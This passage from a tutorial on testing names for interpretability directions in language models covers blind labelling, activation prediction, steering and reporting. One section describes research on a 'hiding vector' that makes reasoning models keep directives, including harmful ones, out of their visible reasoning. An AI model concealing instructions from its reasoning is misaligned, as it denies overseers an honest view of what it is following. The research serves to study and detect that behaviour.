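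| New prompt | Apology | Bad news | Refund request | Complaint | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry I stepped on your foot." | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| "My kettle arrived broken. I want my money back." | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| "The storm destroyed the harbour." | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| "You promised to stop drumming at midnight, and you haven't." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| "I loved the hotel, but my plans changed. Please refund my second night." | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
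| Mean squared error | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.03 | |

"Complaint" fits best by a wide margin. The other three names have larger errors than the 0.12 that would come from predicting the average value (0.48) for every prompt. The kettle prompt doesn't distinguish between three of the names, but it confirms that the direction still responds to the original kind of email. A real test would average each row over dozens of prompts with varied wording.

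A broader name, such as "dissatisfaction", might also fit these results, but it implies high values for untested prompts, such as a gloomy diary entry. If several names fit all the results, the researcher should keep the narrowest, because it implies the fewest untested predictions. "Refund request" is too narrow, because the prompt about drumming has a high value and doesn't mention a refund.

### Blind labelling

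A researcher who wrote the prompts already has a name in mind and will tend to see it in the tokens. To avoid this, she can ask a colleague or a language model to name the direction without telling them what she was looking for. They can work from its token lists, or from the prompts in a general collection that score highest and lowest along it.

She should also include decoys, such as token lists from random mixtures of her activations. If the labeller names the decoys just as confidently, its confidence is weak evidence that the component's name is right. She could also take decoys from an untrained copy of the model. Méloux and colleagues point out that several common methods, including sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights.

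Matching is easier to score than free naming. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) used a matching test on neurons, the individual units in a model's feed-forward layers. They split each neuron's weights into simpler directions and had a language model describe each one. A second language model then saw a text that activated the neuron and five descriptions, one for the direction that best matched the text and four from other neurons. The second model picked the right description 49 to 60% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

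A vague description can do well on this test because the alternatives are usually about unrelated topics. A researcher testing a component's name could make the test harder by using the rival names as the alternatives.

### Predicting activations on unseen text

If a name is right, someone who knows only the name should be able to predict which new texts have high values. Avrahamy and colleagues tested descriptions of neurons this way. For each description, they had a language model write 40 texts that fitted it and 40 that didn't. The description passed if the neuron's activations were significantly higher on the texts that fitted, at the 5% level.

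Depending on the model and layer, 46 to 71% of the descriptions passed. The random baseline passed 17 to 25% of the time, more than the roughly 5% that a 5% significance level would suggest, possibly because text about any definite topic activates many neurons more than neutral text does. The baseline is therefore a better standard than the significance level. The test is also not very demanding, because with 40 texts in each set, a gap of about 0.37 standard deviations is enough to pass.

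*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used three other tests on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. Given the description, a judge model was 95% accurate at telling passages where the neuron fired from random text. The descriptions could also be used to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

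In the remaining test, the judge used the description to estimate the neuron's activation at each token. Switching the neuron off made the model's predictions worse, and putting the estimated activations in its place undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo. This test is stricter than detection because the judge has to estimate how strongly the neuron fires as well as whether it fires.

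The 95% is weaker evidence than it seems, because random text rarely resembles the text that activates a particular neuron. In the constructed example, "complaint", "refund request" and even "customer email" would all separate the original complaints from random web pages. The unseen texts need to include near misses, such as the cheerful refund request. The researcher can have a judge rate how well each text fits each rival name, then check which name's ratings correlate best with h·v.

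The texts must also be new to whoever chose the name. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a neuron's activations as feedback to revise its description. This is a sensible way to improve a name, but texts used to revise it can no longer test it fairly.

### Food, pets and temperature

The steering test from the previous section shows that "food" can be too simple a name for the difference between "hot dog" and "cold dog", even though the top tokens make it the obvious choice. In that test, Tuomi used axes for edibility, petness and temperature. He built the first two by subtracting the average activation for objects, such as rocks and chairs, from the averages for foods and for pets. The temperature axis compares phrases such as "hot soup" and "cold soup".

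The table adds three layers. It shows how much of each axis the difference contains and the food share after steering, which is the probability of food words divided by the combined probability of food and animal words.

| Layer of Phi-2 | Edibility in the difference | Petness | Temperature | Food share, edibility only | Petness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | +15 | −11 | +17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
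| 16 | +16 | −14 | +16 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| 20 | +21 | −20 | +15 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 24 | +43 | −37 | +18 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Temperature alone left the food share at 0.00 in all four layers. This makes sense, since a hot dog is still food when cold. A researcher who knew only the prompts might well have named the direction "temperature", because "hot" and "cold" are the only words that differ between them.

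The best name can depend on the layer. At layer 20, the prediction needs both of the other changes, so "food rather than pet" is a better name than "food". At layer 24, changing edibility alone moves the share to 0.53, so "food" is easier to defend there.

The food share can make an effect look smaller than it is, because a probability close to 0 barely moves until the evidence on the two sides is nearly balanced. Log-odds show such changes more clearly:

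log-odds = ln(share / (1 − share))

At layer 20, the log-odds are about −3.5 with edibility alone, −4.6 with petness alone and +3.9 with both. If the two effects simply add, the log-odds before any change must have been about

−3.5 − 4.6 − 3.9 = −12.0

which is a food share of about 6 in a million. Tuomi gives the starting share as 0.00, which fits this figure but would also fit 0.004. From a starting share of 0.004, adding the two effects would give only 0.07, so the two axes would have to reinforce each other to reach 0.98. The rounded figures can't distinguish these cases. If the effects do simply add, pushing about 1.4 times as far along edibility would be enough to reach even odds without any change in petness.

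Tuomi notes that the axes overlap (a cosine of 0.37) and that the experiment covers one pair of prompts in one model. The name "petness" is also untested. The list behind it contains pets such as poodles, which are also animals, so the axis might represent animals in general. Repeating the experiment with wolves and foxes would help decide between the two names.

Tuomi's five comparisons of "hot dog" with other dogs are also relevant to the name. At the word "dog", the five activation differences had cosines of 0.72 to 0.84 with each other, and Tuomi concludes that the signal is about food rather than temperature or emotion. Some of this similarity is automatic, because all five differences use the same "hot dog" activation. If all six activations were equally far apart, the cosines would be 0.5. The measured cosines are well above that, so the differences seem to have something else in common.

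### A direction first named "hiding"

In *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models*, Shi, Tifft and Xing (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They wrote pairs of prompts that each gave the model a directive, and in one prompt of each pair they also told it not to mention its instructions while reasoning. They then took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt and called it a hiding vector.

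When Shi and colleagues projected the vector onto the vocabulary, the readable tokens in the later layers were about the system prompt and following instructions strictly, and had little to do with the content of the directive. So they also describe the vector as a "do not reference the system prompt" direction. This narrower name matches the contrast they used, since the only difference within each pair was the instruction not to mention the prompt.

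The model probably didn't copy these tokens from that instruction, although the instruction refers to the system prompt. Copied words should appear at the end of the direction that corresponds to the prompts with the instruction, and these tokens appear at the opposite end. We would expect this if the direction makes the model less likely to mention its system prompt. But the activations came from the first token of the reasoning, so the tokens might instead reflect how the reasoning usually begins when nothing forbids the model to mention its instructions.

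Other prompts could test whether "hiding" fits the direction better than the narrower name, "do not reference the system prompt". For instance, the researcher could ask for a story in which the narrator keeps a birthday party secret. The activations should have a high value along the direction if "hiding" is the right name, and a low value if the narrower name is right.

The direction's name doesn't need to mention harm. Shi and colleagues computed the direction once from harmless directives and once from harmful ones, and in MiniMax-M2.5 the cosine between the two was 0.80. With half the data, the cosine was 0.72, compared with 0.82 to 0.88 between directions computed from two halves of the same set. Most of the direction is therefore common to both kinds of directive, but a smaller part depends on the kind. In Qwen3-14B, the two directions were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.97.

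Shi and colleagues also tested rival explanations for one of their behavioural results. The models' reasoning revealed harmful directives more often than harmless ones, but the harmful directives also conflicted more with the expert role that the prompt assigned to the model. Either harm or this conflict could explain the difference, so the researchers added harmful directives that suited the role and harmless ones that didn't. When they analysed both factors together, conflict with the role had a clear effect, and harm had no significant effect of its own (p = 0.22).

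### What a unit responds to and what it writes

Researchers can describe a neuron by the texts that activate it or by the tokens whose scores it raises. These descriptions can disagree because a neuron has separate weights for input and output. In the models that Avrahamy and colleagues studied, a neuron adds the following vector to the residual stream:

σ(w_gate · x) (w_in · x) w_out

Here x is the activation that enters the feed-forward part, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The weights w_gate and w_in determine how strongly the neuron fires, while w_out determines what it adds. The formula doesn't require w_out to be related to the same words as the other two.

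*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. A researcher who looked only at the activating texts would have to work out what password cracking and the Gospels have in common, but the neuron's output shows a much simpler connection, the name "John".

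The sign matters here too. In practice, this neuron's activation is negative when it contributes, so it adds a positive multiple of −w_out. Someone who projected w_out and read only the positive end of the list would miss "John".

Disagreement of this kind doesn't necessarily mean that a neuron's output combines unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

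A principal component has only one vector, v, so its two descriptions are more closely connected. Let s = h·v be an activation's position along the component, and let s̄ be the average position. Among the activations used to compute the component, the best linear prediction of h from s is

h̄ + (s − s̄) · Cv / (vᵀCv) = h̄ + (s − s̄) · v

where C is the covariance matrix. The two sides are equal because Cv = λv for a principal component. Prompts with high values therefore tend to differ from the average along v itself. This isn't generally true of a direction from a trained probe, where Cv can point somewhere quite different from v.

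But the equation covers only one layer, and later layers may use the component to produce different words. In the constructed customer emails, "sorry" was a top token even though apologies had low values along the component. The model may well be about to write an apology for the faulty kettle. If so, a careful label would say both that the component responds to complaints and that it helps produce apologies.

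### Labels that change with the dataset

Bolukbasi and colleagues described a related problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), which studies an earlier Google language model. They found, according to Shone and Dunlap's summary, that explanations of neurons change with the dataset. If a researcher searches only film reviews for the texts that most activate a neuron, the explanation can cover only how the neuron responds to film reviews.

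A researcher can test the name of a principal component this way by keeping v fixed and finding the texts that score highest and lowest on it in a second collection, such as news reports or forum posts.

The text used to fit a Jacobian lens can also change the top tokens. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, lenses fitted on English and on Chinese text gave different top tokens from each other on every prompt at one layer of Ministral-3-8B. When two lenses were fitted on different text in the same language, their top tokens differed on at most 10% of prompts at that layer.

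The two lenses gave more similar results than their top tokens suggest. The researchers broke down the rows of W_U into features that several tokens can share, such as one for related words in different languages. In up to 78% of prompts, the same feature contributed most to the top token in both lenses. So two lists of top tokens can support the same name even if they have no tokens in common.

A single token can also fit more than one name. "Bug" has one row in W_U whether it means an insect or a software fault. In *Sparse Readout Prism*'s example about a programmer, software features contributed most to the score for "bug", but a reader who sees only "bug" in a list of top tokens can't tell which meaning applies.

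### Using both kinds of evidence

Recent methods increasingly base their descriptions on both inputs and outputs. Avrahamy and colleagues report that Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) got better descriptions by using a neuron's activating texts and its vocabulary projection together than by using either alone. Avrahamy and colleagues do the same for the simpler directions within each neuron. They give a language model a direction's top 50 tokens and the texts that activate it most, and then combine the descriptions.

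They compared the results with two other kinds of description for 150 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. One used only activating texts, with a scoring step to select good descriptions. The other used activating texts and the neuron's whole vocabulary projection. A judge model saw a new text that activated the neuron and chose the description that explained it better. The judge made each comparison twice, with the order of the descriptions swapped the second time, and they counted a win only if both choices agreed.

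On texts that activated the neurons moderately (ranked 100 to 500), the new descriptions beat the text-only descriptions 63 to 69% of the time. On the strongest texts, they were nearly tied with the descriptions from texts and tokens. A name that comes from extreme examples can therefore explain those examples well and still miss much of what a unit does. This is a good reason to test a component's name on prompts from the middle of the range as well as from the ends.

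In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using their activating passages, automatic descriptions and Jacobian-lens tokens, then used these neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So the descriptions were accurate enough to find useful neurons, though this doesn't show that every part of each description was right.

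### What to report

A short report of the evidence lets readers judge a name for themselves. The table shows an example for Tuomi's comparison, which concerns a difference between two prompts. A report on a component would need the same information, plus the component's eigenvalue and those of its neighbours.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Data | "The hot dog was" minus "The cold dog was" |
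| Model, layer and position | Phi-2, layer 20, at "was" |
| Tokens at one end | Food words and fragments, such as "tast" |
| Tokens at the other end | Animal words, such as "Paw" |
| Token strength | "Delicious" reaches an energy fraction of 1.9% by layer 24, above the 0.89% threshold |
| Changes to the prompts | Four other adjectives in place of "cold", compared at "dog" |
| Rivals rejected | Temperature at all four layers tested; edibility alone and petness alone at layer 20 |
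| Rivals still open | Animals in general instead of pets |
| Name | "Food rather than pet" |

The report should also specify the projection, which matters more as the lenses change. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved Jacobian lens that fits a separate correction to each cluster of activations and filters out spurious tokens. Such a filter can make a list easier to read, but readers can't judge how clean the original list was unless they know the filter was used.

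Sometimes the evidence doesn't favour any name. The top tokens may be below the threshold, or the researcher may not have tested prompts that distinguish between the possible names. She should then use a neutral name that includes the dataset and layer, such as "component 2 of the customer emails, layer 20", and list the possible interpretations beside it. The same direction could be component 5 in another set of prompts, so other researchers need these details to find it and test their own names for it.
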